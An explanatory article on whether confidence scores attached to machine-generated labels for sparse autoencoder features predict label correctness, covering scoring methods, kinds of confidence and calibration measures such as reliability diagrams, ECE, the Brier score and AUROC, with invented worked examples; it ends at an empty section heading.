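# Does confidence in an automatically generated feature label predict whether the label is correct?

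## What is a feature label, and what do its confidence and correctness mean?

Automated interpretability is a branch of AI research in which one language model writes short descriptions of the units inside another neural network. A network computes with long lists of unnamed numbers, and the descriptions should tell people what each number tracks. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Researchers have since moved on to collections of millions of units. The research group EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that describing 1.5 million units of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an openly available model, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. Nobody can check that many descriptions by hand, so it is tempting to decide which to trust by using a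 number that comes with each one, such as a rating of how sure the model was. Several quite different calculations produce such numbers, and a description can be correct in more than one sense.

A feature is a single unit inside a network that takes a value, called its activation, on each input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows a feature to be any function that turns the network's input into one number, such as a neuron or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). A label is a short text that describes what a feature responds to; papers also call it an explanation, a description or an interpretation. Two labels from *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are "Java import statements" and "Binary search loop condition". The second belongs to a feature that fires only on the less-than-or-equal sign inside a binary search, so the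 label describes both the symbol and where it appears.

Most neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. To get around this, researchers train a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the activations at one point in a model into a much longer list of features and sets all but a few of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up one direction per remaining feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. The network is trained to make the rebuilt activations as close to the originals as possible. Zhuo and colleagues expanded 2,048 numbers into 1,048,576 features, of which at most 100 are active on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

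### From activating texts to a label

An invented feature, borrowed from an example of EleutherAI's, fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Leo Gao found a similar but real "don't stop" neuron during the work of Bills and colleagues. He was also the first on that team to notice that the generated explanations were too broad.

The first step is to run the model over a large body of text and record where the feature is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used 10 million tokens for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For the "stop" feature, the recorded text would include lines like "please don't stop the music" and "it won't stop raining".

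Next, a language model called the explainer receives a sample of these texts and writes a phrase as the label. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. They put markers around the active tokens and listed the activation strengths after each excerpt. Zhuo and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and gave it the five strongest excerpts, five random ones, the depth of the layer, and the tokens that the feature makes the model being studied more or less likely to write next. For the invented feature, the explainer might write "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, or "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow.

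Which error occurs depends heavily on the sample of excerpts. If the feature activates most strongly after "don't", the strongest excerpts may not include "won't". Paulo and colleagues saw the same problem with a feature for the word "buffer". From the strongest excerpts, the explainer wrote a label about things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range of activations also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting label did much better in tests. But a wide sample can also make the label worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explainer missed the pattern among the weaker excerpts and wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles.

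### Testing the label on new text

In the third step, a scorer, which can be a model or a person, uses the label to try to predict the feature's activity. The test texts must be new, because a label can fit the excerpts it was based on and still fail on others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate sets of articles for writing labels and testing them, and has two language models test each other's labels.

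Three kinds of test are common. In simulation, which comes from Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In detection, the scorer reads a whole excerpt and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the scorer sees an excerpt with some words highlighted and judges whether those words fit the label. In about half the cases, the experimenter has highlighted the wrong words. For example, given the label "the word 'stop'" and the excerpt "it won't stop raining", a scorer would pass all three tests by placing the activation on "stop", predicting that the feature fires in the excerpt, and rejecting a version with "raining" highlighted.

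The same label can score very differently under different scoring methods. Paulo and colleagues examined a label that described verbs connecting a subject to further information, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection. The scorer recognised the right verbs when they were highlighted, but the label was too vague about context for it to pick out the right excerpts. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation, because simulation also required the scorer to identify which part of the address the feature fires on.

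Papers can report different statistics for the same test. The detection score in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) is the share of excerpts that the scorer classifies correctly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random activating excerpt ranks above a random non-activating one. A detection score of 0.7 therefore means something different in each paper. All of these are explanation scores, which measure how well a label predicts a feature's behaviour on test inputs.

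### Precision, recall and the "pets" neuron

Most kinds of labeling error involve covering too much or too little. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with a made-up neuron and six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three, so the right label is "pet". Recall is the share of images activating the neuron that fit the label. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

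| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" applies to all three images that activate the neuron, so it has the same perfect recall as "pet", but it also applies to three images that don't activate it. "Dog" applies only to images that activate the neuron, so it has the same perfect precision as "pet", but it misses the cat. Neither recall nor precision alone is enough to identify "pet" as the correct label, but IoU is. Oikarinen and colleagues developed general sanity tests for metrics from this example. A common alternative to IoU is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is also high only when both are high.

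*Steering LLMs?* (2026), which matches features to labels from a dataset, treats high precision with low recall, or the reverse, as a likely sign that the label names a sub-category or super-category of the right one. In the invented example, "the word 'stop'" is the broader category and "'stop' after 'don't'" is the narrower one, just as "animal" is broader than "dog".

### What a correct label gets right

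*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, calls a feature description a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. The weakest test of that hypothesis is whether the label predicts the feature's activity on ordinary new text, and a label that passes is correct in a weak sense. Suppose the label "the word 'stop'" leaves out half of what a feature does, and a scorer uses it to judge 100 activating excerpts and 100 random ones. The scorer predicts activity in all the activating excerpts and, since few random excerpts contain the word, in perhaps one of the random ones. The incomplete label still produces 199 right answers out of 200.

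A stricter test checks the label against texts chosen to make it fail. If the random excerpts are replaced with 100 that contain "stop" in other settings ("the bus stop", "stop the car"), the same scorer marks every excerpt as a match, so its accuracy drops to 50%. EleutherAI proposed finding such texts automatically by looking at features with similar decoder directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this, using up to 50 excerpts per feature on which a similar feature fires and the labelled one does not. However, the texts have to suit what the label claims. According to the survey, a label for a grammatical feature should still hold when the words change, but a label for a particular word should not be expected to.

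Both of these standards concern what activates a feature. A label may also imply something about what the feature does, which researchers test by raising or removing the feature's activation while the model writes and examining the resulting text. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on words about cats and, when researchers amplify it, makes the model favour words like "cute" and "lovely". The label "cats" correctly describes the input but doesn't describe this effect. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite case, a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation but whose activating text has no simple description. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tests effects by asking a language model whether a label matches text that the network wrote with the feature turned up, compared with text it wrote with the feature removed. For the invented feature,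 turning it up might make an "-ing" verb more likely as the next word. Neither candidate label describes that effect, but it would be odd to count this against them unless someone meant to use the label to steer the model.

The clearest way to judge whether a label is correct is to compare it with an answer known in advance. The "pets" neuron has such an answer because Oikarinen and colleagues invented the neuron. Features in a real sparse autoencoder have no known answer, which is the main reason people use predictive tests instead.

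### Activation oracles

Known answers are easier to get for a related tool, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, record activations while the model under study reads a prompt, rescale them, and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions in a second prompt. The rest of the second prompt is an ordinary question, such as whether the sentiment is positive.

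One test of activation oracles uses 20 copies of a model, each trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle has to name the word. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) chose this task for their study of confidence, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, because no judge has to grade the answers. The word never appears in the text, so the oracle has to get it from the activations. Without them, it could be right at most one time in twenty.

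A feature label is a claim about one unit on every input the model could receive, while an oracle answers a particular question about the activations from one prompt. A label such as "the word 'stop'" can also be partly right, whereas an oracle's answer that the secret word is "moon" is either right or wrong. Evidence about an oracle's confidence therefore applies to feature labels only by analogy. The two tools do overlap, because the oracles built by Karvonen and colleagues can also take a feature's direction as input. The answer is then a feature label, and as usual there is no known correct label to check it against. The team tried adding feature labelling to the training tasks but dropped it after mixed results.

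### Where "correct" begins

Measuring how often labels are correct requires a cutoff that turns a graded score into a yes or no. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* drops explanations with a detection score of 0.7 or less from one of its analyses, to reduce noise from poor ones. That cutoff is reasonable, but so are others, and the share of labels counted as correct depends on which one is used. In one of the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, the median detection score was 0.74, and the middle half of the labels scored between 0.63 and 0.85. Three quarters of those labels would count as correct with a cutoff of 0.63, half with 0.74, and a quarter with 0.85.

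The cutoff for counting a label as correct affects calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the success rate. For a well-calibrated explainer, 80% of the labels given 80% confidence should be correct. An explainer that gave every label in that experiment 75% confidence would look perfectly calibrated under the lowest cutoff and very overconfident under the highest, with the same labels and confidences. A very low cutoff can also count labels as correct when they are unrelated to their features. Paulo and colleagues scored random labels of this kind, and a quarter of them reached 0.58 or more.

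Because activations vary in strength, precision, recall and IoU require a second threshold, above which a feature counts as active. Oikarinen and colleagues count only activations above some high percentile, while others count any activation above zero. Suppose the "stop" feature fires strongly after "don't" and faintly after "won't". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is then correct under a high percentile threshold but too narrow under a zero threshold.

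The scores also vary when the scoring is repeated. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and anything under 0.5 is poor. When they redrew the activating examples at random, detection scores reached only 0.18 for features of one model and 0.07 for the other. A label with a score near the cutoff can therefore change from correct to incorrect when the sample changes. They tested only this consistency, not whether the scores measure interpretability.

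### Five numbers that people call confidence

Stated confidence, the most literal kind, is a number or word the explainer gives to show how sure it is. Zhuo and colleagues ask GPT-5.5 to rate its confidence in each label as High, Medium or Low. Their instructions reserve High for evidence that is "coherent, repeated, and specific" and Low for evidence that is weak, sparse or contradictory. If the model sees no pattern, it should answer "Uninterpretable" with Low. The rating therefore describes the evidence in the prompt. Ten excerpts that all contain "stop" meet the standard for High, and would get that rating even if the explainer overlooked the "don't" before each "stop". A researcher can check whether High labels succeed more often than Low ones, but has to assign percentages to the ratings before measuring calibration.

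In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), human participants describe features of vision models and rate their confidence on a five-point scale. Low confidence and disagreement between participants together suggest that a feature is ambiguous. A participant who is highly confident in an implausible description has misread the feature.

Token probability measures confidence without asking the explainer how confident it is. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the product over a label's tokens is the probability of that exact wording. A label of five tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of 0.33. Torrielli and colleagues compute this probability for the oracle's answer word. They expected it to be too low, because one answer can be written in many forms and each form gets only part of the probability. The problem should be worse for labels, because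 wordings such as "'stop' after a negation" and "the verb 'stop' following 'don't' or 'won't'" split the probability while meaning nearly the same thing.

Agreement among repeated samples can measure confidence without depending on a label's exact wording. Torrielli and colleagues ask the oracle the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and take the share of the most common answer as the confidence. This is easy with single words, but with free-text labels someone must first decide which phrases count as the same. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this by choosing labels for vision neurons from a fixed list of concepts. They also rerun the labelling 100 times on resampled images, rather than repeating the question on the same data, and count the votes for each concept.

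The votes measure stability, which Yan and colleagues distinguish from faithfulness, or whether the concept captures what the neuron does. An explainer that misses the "don't" every time will write "the word 'stop'" in all 20 runs, so its label will be stable but wrong. Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance that a set of frequently chosen concepts includes the right one, but they assume that the right concept is on the list and matches the neuron better than every other concept by a fixed margin.

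Some authors use the explanation score itself as the confidence. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) computes F1 on held-out samples as "a lightweight proxy for description confidence". An F1 of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the label is right. If "correct" means an F1 above a chosen threshold on those same samples, the score already determines whether the label is correct, and there is nothing left to predict. A label with an F1 of 0.8 would be correct at a threshold of 0.7 and incorrect at 0.9. The score can only predict a different result, such as how the label performs on fresh texts, on harder ones, or under intervention.

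The last kind of confidence is the scorer's. Paulo and colleagues note that in detection and fuzzing, the probabilities of the scorer's answers measure its certainty about each text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* records the log odds of Yes over No for every excerpt; log odds of 2 correspond to a probability of about 0.88 for Yes.

All five could be attached to the label "the word 'stop'", with invented values:

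| Kind of confidence | Value | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the explainer | High | the label |
| Token probability | 0.33 | this wording of the label |
| Agreement | 20 of 20 samples | the label |
| Explanation score (detection accuracy) | 0.995 | the label |
| Scorer's probability on "the bus stop" | 0.88 | whether the feature fires in this text |

The first four apply to the label as a whole, so we compare them with whether the label is correct, which gives one outcome per label. The scorer's probability applies to whether the feature fires in one excerpt, so a test on 200 excerpts gives 200 outcomes for a single label. A scorer can predict these outcomes well even when its results are little evidence about the label. For example, if the label is the useless "various words" and half the test excerpts activate the feature, a scorer that answers 50% every time is perfectly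 calibrated.

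## How do you bin confidence against success and read the resulting curve?

You can tell little from a single label, because even a perfectly calibrated explainer is wrong on about 20% of the labels it gives 80% confidence. Researchers therefore collect many labels, group those with similar confidence, and compare each group's mean confidence with its success rate, the share of its labels that are correct. They usually plot this comparison as a reliability diagram.

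Weather forecasters worked out most of the method. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts into five classes by their probability. The forecasts had some relation to the weather, but it rained at most half the time in every class, even the one for probabilities of 80% and above. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

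### From labels to a diagram

The first step is to define success before looking at the confidences, for example as a detection accuracy of at least 0.7 on 100 new excerpts. A researcher who picks the cutoff afterwards can move the whole curve up or down. The definition also has to cover cases where the explainer writes "Uninterpretable" instead of a label, which could count as failures or be excluded. Torrielli and colleagues had a similar problem with activation oracles, one of which left 14% of its free-text answers empty. They counted empty answers as incorrect for every confidence method they tested.

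Next, the researcher draws labels at random from the whole collection that the result should apply to. Examples printed in papers are a poor sample because they were chosen for clarity. A collection with its low-scoring labels already removed is also a poor sample because its success rate is too high. If few labels have low confidence, the researcher can reasonably draw extra ones from the low end. The success rate within each confidence group stays valid, but any average over all the labels then needs weights that restore the original proportions.

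The explainer has to give its confidence before the scorer tests the label. If it revises its confidence after seeing the score, the experiment measures how well it can copy a score. The label's wording also has to stay fixed, because confidence given for "the word 'stop'" doesn't carry over to a later version that adds "after 'don't'".

The researcher then sorts the labels into bins by confidence and plots one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical axis. If the confidence is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Each point needs an interval to show how large that variation could be. The diagram also needs the number of labels in each bin, usually as a small histogram underneath, because otherwise a point based on five labels looks as reliable as one based on five hundred. *Decision Models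 as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) leaves out bins with fewer than 25 items, which avoids noisy points but can hide how rarely a model expresses low confidence.

### An invented example with 400 labels

In this invented example, an explainer labels 400 randomly chosen features and uses only five confidence values, so each value can have its own bin.

| Confidence | Labels | Correct | Success rate | 95% interval | Gap |
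|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 33 | 0.55 | 0.42 to 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 44 | 0.55 | 0.44 to 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 160 | 96 | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 52 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.75 | 0.30 |

These are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions in small samples. For a success rate p among n labels, the formula is

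(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 9 correct out of 20, the interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.66. It contains the explainer's confidence of 0.5, but it would also contain 0.3 or 0.6, so this bin gives almost no evidence about calibration. In the other four bins, the confidence is above the top of the interval, so an explainer with these results is overconfident whenever it gives a confidence of 0.7 or more.

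The mean confidence is (20 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.8 + 160 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.95) / 400 = 336/400 = 0.84. The explainer got 234 of the 400 labels right, a success rate of 0.585.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gaps in one number. It is the average distance between success rate and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the labels:

ECE = (20 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.15 + 80 × 0.25 + 160 × 0.30 + 80 × 0.30) / 400 = 102/400 = 0.255.

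A typical label's confidence is therefore about 25 percentage points away from its bin's success rate. Here the ECE equals the difference between the average confidence (0.84) and the overall success rate (0.585), because every bin errs in the same direction. If the explainer were underconfident in some bins and overconfident in others, those errors would offset each other in the overall averages but not in the ECE.

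The name "expected calibration error" (ECE) comes from Naeini and colleagues (2015). The most common version uses 15 bins of equal width and follows Guo and colleagues (2017), whose work on neural networks made the measure popular. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E as "estimated", since the number is estimated from a sample.

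### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the mean squared difference between each label's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 for a correct label and 0 for an incorrect one. A lower score is better. A correct label with confidence 0.9 adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and an incorrect one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the 160 labels at 0.9 add 96 × 0.01 + 64 × 0.81 = 52.8. The five groups add 5, 16.2, 24.8, 52.8 and 25.4, for a total of 124.2, and dividing by the 400 labels gives a Brier score of 0.3105. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice the modern value.

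In 1973 the meteorologist A. H. Murphy split the score into three parts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, write the split as

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and success rate, so a lower value is better, despite the name. In the example it is (20 × 0.05² + 60 × 0.15² + 80 × 0.25² + 160 × 0.30² + 80 × 0.30²) / 400 = 0.070.

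Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's success rate and the overall success rate. It is high when the confidences separate labels that mostly succeed from labels that mostly fail. In the example, the bins' success rates run only from 0.45 to 0.65, and most labels are in bins close to the overall rate of 0.585, so resolution is 0.0023.

Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, and here it is 0.585 × (1 − 0.585) = 0.2428. It is largest when half the labels are correct. Together the parts give 0.070 − 0.0023 + 0.2428 = 0.3105. The sum is exact because all the labels in a bin have the same confidence. If confidences varied within bins, Murphy's formula would hold only approximately.

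Suppose the explainer gave every label a confidence of 0.585, the overall success rate. Reliability and resolution would both be zero, and the Brier score would be 0.2428, which is better than 0.3105. The explainer's varied confidences are therefore worse than a single number with no information about individual labels. The comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody knows the success rate in advance. As Brier pointed out, a forecaster has to estimate the usual frequency from past records. But a rough estimate would be enough, since a constant c scores 0.2428 + (c − 0.585)², and any constant from 0.33 to 0.84 beats the explainer. Even its own mean confidence of 0.84, repeated for every label, would score 0.308.

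Even a leading European weather model can fail in the same way. Dimitriadis and colleagues scored 86 of its daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the observed frequency of rain. They did separate wetter days from drier ones, which lowered the score by 0.044 (the resolution-like term), but miscalibration raised it by 0.066.

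### What the shape of the curve means

A curve below the diagonal means overconfidence, as in the invented example, where labels with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time. A curve above it means underconfidence, so someone who discards every label with confidence below 0.7 would throw away many labels that succeed more than 70% of the time.

A curve parallel to the diagonal means that the confidence is wrong by a constant amount. Suppose labels with confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 succeed 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. Success still rises by 10 points for every 10 points of confidence, but the confidences are all 20 points too high, so subtracting 0.2 corrects them. The curve in the 400-label example is much flatter than the diagonal. From the first bin to the last, confidence rises by 45 points and success by only 20, so subtracting a constant can't correct it. A flatter curve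 can also cross the diagonal, with underconfidence on the left and overconfidence on the right.

If the curve is horizontal, labels with high confidence succeed no more often than labels with low confidence, so confidence is useless for choosing between labels. This is true even if the curve touches the diagonal at one point, where confidence looks well calibrated.

Sometimes the points clump in one place instead of forming a curve. The clump shows whether the model is overconfident on average, but it has no slope, so it cannot show whether success rises with confidence. Torrielli and colleagues tested activation oracles whose written confidences appear in a reliability diagram as a single point at high confidence.

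Language models that write their confidence as a number often use the same few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify the sentences of a standard sentiment dataset and give a confidence for each answer. The model used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. They found the same tendency on three other datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Success meant choosing the correct class, which is a simpler criterion than a correct feature label, but there is no apparent reason to expect the same models to spread their confidence values more evenly for feature labels.

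Confidences from token probabilities can clump in a different way. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, asked models whether their own answers were correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered trivia questions, 25% of the confidences were below 0.1, 5.6% were between 0.1 and 0.9, and the rest were 0.9 or above. A reliability diagram for this model would have too few answers in the middle bins to give reliable estimates there, although the model can in principle output any value between 0 and 1.

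### Choosing the bins

When the explainer uses only a few confidence values, one bin per value works best. With fixed boundaries, the grouping can depend on which bin a boundary value is assigned to. For example, with ten bins of equal width, labels at 0.90 and 0.95 share a bin only if 0.90 is assigned to the bin above it.

With continuous confidences, such as token probabilities, the researcher has to choose between equal-width and equal-count bins. Equal-width bins divide the scale evenly, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. They are easy to read, but if most confidences are near 1, most labels land in the top bin and the other bins are nearly empty. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of labels, so the points on the curve are about equally precise, but a bin may cover a wide range of confidences. In simulations based on real image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count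 bins consistently gave estimates closer to the true calibration error than equal-width bins did.

Equal-count bins work less well with tied confidences. Five bins of 80 would split the 160 invented labels at 0.9 into two arbitrary halves, and any difference between them would come only from the order of the labels in the file. The bins would also merge the labels at 0.5 and 0.7 into one point, with a mean confidence of 0.65 and a success rate of 0.525. The ECE would still be 0.255, because the explainer is overconfident in both groups, but the diagram would no longer show that the explainer's confidence is roughly right at 0.5.

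Merging bins lowers the ECE when their errors have opposite signs. Suppose a bin holds 50 labels with confidence 0.72, of which 41 are correct, and 50 with confidence 0.78, of which 34 are correct. The mean confidence and the success rate are both 0.75, so the bin shows no error, although each half is off by 10 points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add to it. For an image classifier whose confidences they had already adjusted, 15 bins gave an estimated error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the real value was at least twice as large.

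The number of bins can also change the curve substantially. When Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one set of rain forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins, they got three very different diagrams. They instead choose the bins from the data with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which assumes that success never becomes less likely as confidence rises. The algorithm starts with a separate bin for each confidence value. Wherever a bin has a lower success rate than the neighbouring bin of lower confidence, it merges the two and gives them their joint success rate. It repeats this until the curve never falls. The success rates in the 400-label example never fall, so the algorithm would leave them as they are, with a flat stretch at 0.55 between confidences of 0.7 and 0.8. But if an explainer's most confident labels really are worse than its moderately confident ones, the algorithm will flatten the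 drop instead of showing it.

### Small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated explainer would almost never have an ECE of zero. If labels with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time, a bin of ten might still contain seven or nine correct labels, and either difference from eight adds to the ECE. With the bin sizes of the 400-label example, a perfectly calibrated explainer's ECE would average about 0.03. With 40 labels in the same proportions, it would average about 0.10. An ECE of 0.10 from 40 labels is therefore no sign of miscalibration, but an ECE of 0.255 from 400 labels is far larger than chance could produce.

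Roelofs and colleagues estimated how much data it takes to distinguish miscalibration from chance. In their simulations, samples of fewer than 500 cases could reliably reveal only errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 cases. They measured error as a root mean square, which weights large gaps more heavily than the ECE does, but their sample sizes are still a useful order-of-magnitude guide. With 100 labels, you can detect that an explainer is badly overconfident, but you can't confirm that it is well calibrated.

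One remedy is to subtract the error that chance would produce. For the squared error, Kumar and colleagues analyse a correction that subtracts p(1 − p)/(n − 1) from each bin's squared gap, where p is the bin's success rate and n is its number of labels. In the example, this lowers reliability from 0.070 to 0.067, so chance accounts for little of the measured miscalibration.

Another remedy is to plot the expected variation as a consistency band around the diagonal, as Dimitriadis and colleagues do. The band shows where the curve would usually fall if the confidence scores were calibrated. To make one, a researcher randomly marks each label correct or incorrect, using its confidence as the chance of being correct, then recomputes the curve and repeats this many times. If 160 labels each had a 90% chance of being correct, about 138 to 150 would be correct in nine simulations out of ten, whereas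 the invented explainer got 96 correct.

Chance also inflates resolution, because the success rates of small bins differ even when confidence has nothing to do with success. With five bins, 400 labels and an overall success rate of 0.585, confidence scores unrelated to success have an expected resolution of 4 × 0.2428/400 = 0.0024, close to the example's 0.0023. The explainer is clearly overconfident, but it is much less certain that its more confident labels are more likely to succeed.

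### Labels from one layer or model

These calculations treat the labels as independent, but they rarely are. Labels for features in one layer usually share an explainer, a prompt, a body of text and a scorer, and some of the features may be near-copies. If the explainer tends to miss context in that layer, many of its labels will fail for the same reason, and fifty such failures are weaker evidence than fifty independent ones.

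The loss of precision can be large. Suppose the 400 labels came from eight layers, 50 from each, and the outcomes within a layer had a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the overall success rate would then grow by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, as if there were only 116 independent labels. The 95% interval around 0.585 would widen from 0.54–0.63 to 0.50–0.67.

Researchers can get accurate intervals by resampling whole groups instead of single labels. Torrielli and colleagues had 300 samples for each of 20 secret words, so they redrew the words at random and kept all 300 samples of each word together. For feature labels, researchers can redraw whole layers or models, which requires data from several of them. If every label comes from one layer, the data can't show how much layers differ, and the result applies only to that layer.

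Pooling different groups can also hide miscalibration. Suppose labels with 80% confidence succeed 95% of the time in one layer and 65% in another. With equal numbers from each, the combined point is on the diagonal, although the confidence is wrong by 15 points in both layers. For this reason, *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several hospitals, computes calibration separately for each held-out part of the data and then averages the results. Calibration can differ more between groups than between models. Liu and colleagues compared five models that judge whether a text contains a hallucination, meaning false or unsupported content. The dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15%. A curve from one layer of one network may therefore be a poor predictor of the same explainer's calibration in other layers or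 networks.

### Ranking correct labels above incorrect ones

You need calibration to read a confidence of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the label is correct, but picking the best labels only requires discrimination. This is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. When computed over labels instead of excerpts, AUROC is the chance that a random correct label has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every correct label has higher confidence than every incorrect one.

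The 234 correct and 166 incorrect labels in the example form 38,844 pairs. The correct label has the higher confidence in 42% of them and the lower in 32%, and the other 26% are ties. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 0.42 + 0.13 = 0.55. If the labels are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 0.50 to 0.61, which barely excludes, if at all, the 0.5 expected when confidence is unrelated to correctness.

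An accuracy-coverage curve shows what a ranking is worth in practice. The researcher keeps only the most confident labels, lowers the threshold step by step, and plots the success rate of the kept labels against the share kept, which is the coverage:

| Lowest confidence kept | Coverage | Success rate of kept labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 0.650 |
| 0.90 | 60% | 0.617 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.600 |
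| 0.70 | 95% | 0.592 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.585 |

Discarding four fifths of the labels raises the success rate by only 6.5 points. A useless confidence would give a flat line.

When many labels share the same confidence, there are fewer thresholds to choose from. In the example, no threshold keeps half of the labels, because coverage jumps from 20% to 60%. In a sentiment experiment by Merdjanovska and colleagues, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%. Reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

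Clumped confidence scores can also distort comparisons between methods. Joining the few available points with straight lines implies thresholds that don't exist, so Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend a stepped curve. Confidence based on agreement among four repeated answers, which can take very few values, ranked first of five methods with straight lines and last with steps. Tied labels also need a random order, since any other order could put the correct ones first by accident.

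ECE misses discrimination completely, which is why a scorer that always answers 50% can be perfectly calibrated. The 400 invented labels show the same problem for confidence in labels, with two imaginary alternatives to the explainer's confidences:

| Confidences for the same 400 labels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explainer's own | 0.255 | 0.311 | 0.55 |
| 0.585 for every label | 0 | 0.243 | 0.50 |
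| 0.9 for correct labels, 0.8 for incorrect ones | 0.39 | 0.271 | 1 |

The constant has the best ECE but can't separate correct labels from wrong ones. The confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 separate them perfectly but have the worst ECE of the three. Even the Brier score, which depends on both calibration and discrimination, is better for the constant. A researcher who chose a confidence by ECE alone would therefore reject the one that identifies every wrong label.

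Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, a calibration study of models that predict the activity of chemical compounds, classifies calibration errors such as ECE as improper. An explainer that can distinguish its weak labels from its strong ones can still get a perfect ECE by ignoring the difference and reporting its average success rate for every label.

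Real models can also have nearly the same discrimination but very different calibration. Xie and colleagues measured both on a multiple-choice task in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a text. They took confidence from the probabilities of the answer options and computed ECE with ten equal-count bins. The 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.016, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.182. The two models' confidences are almost equally useful for choosing which answers to check first, but only GLM-4's can be read as probabilities. Recalibration can often correct the scale of confidences like Qwen3's, but if it only stretches or shifts the scale, it doesn't change the ranking.

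## Does a high explanation score mark a correct label?

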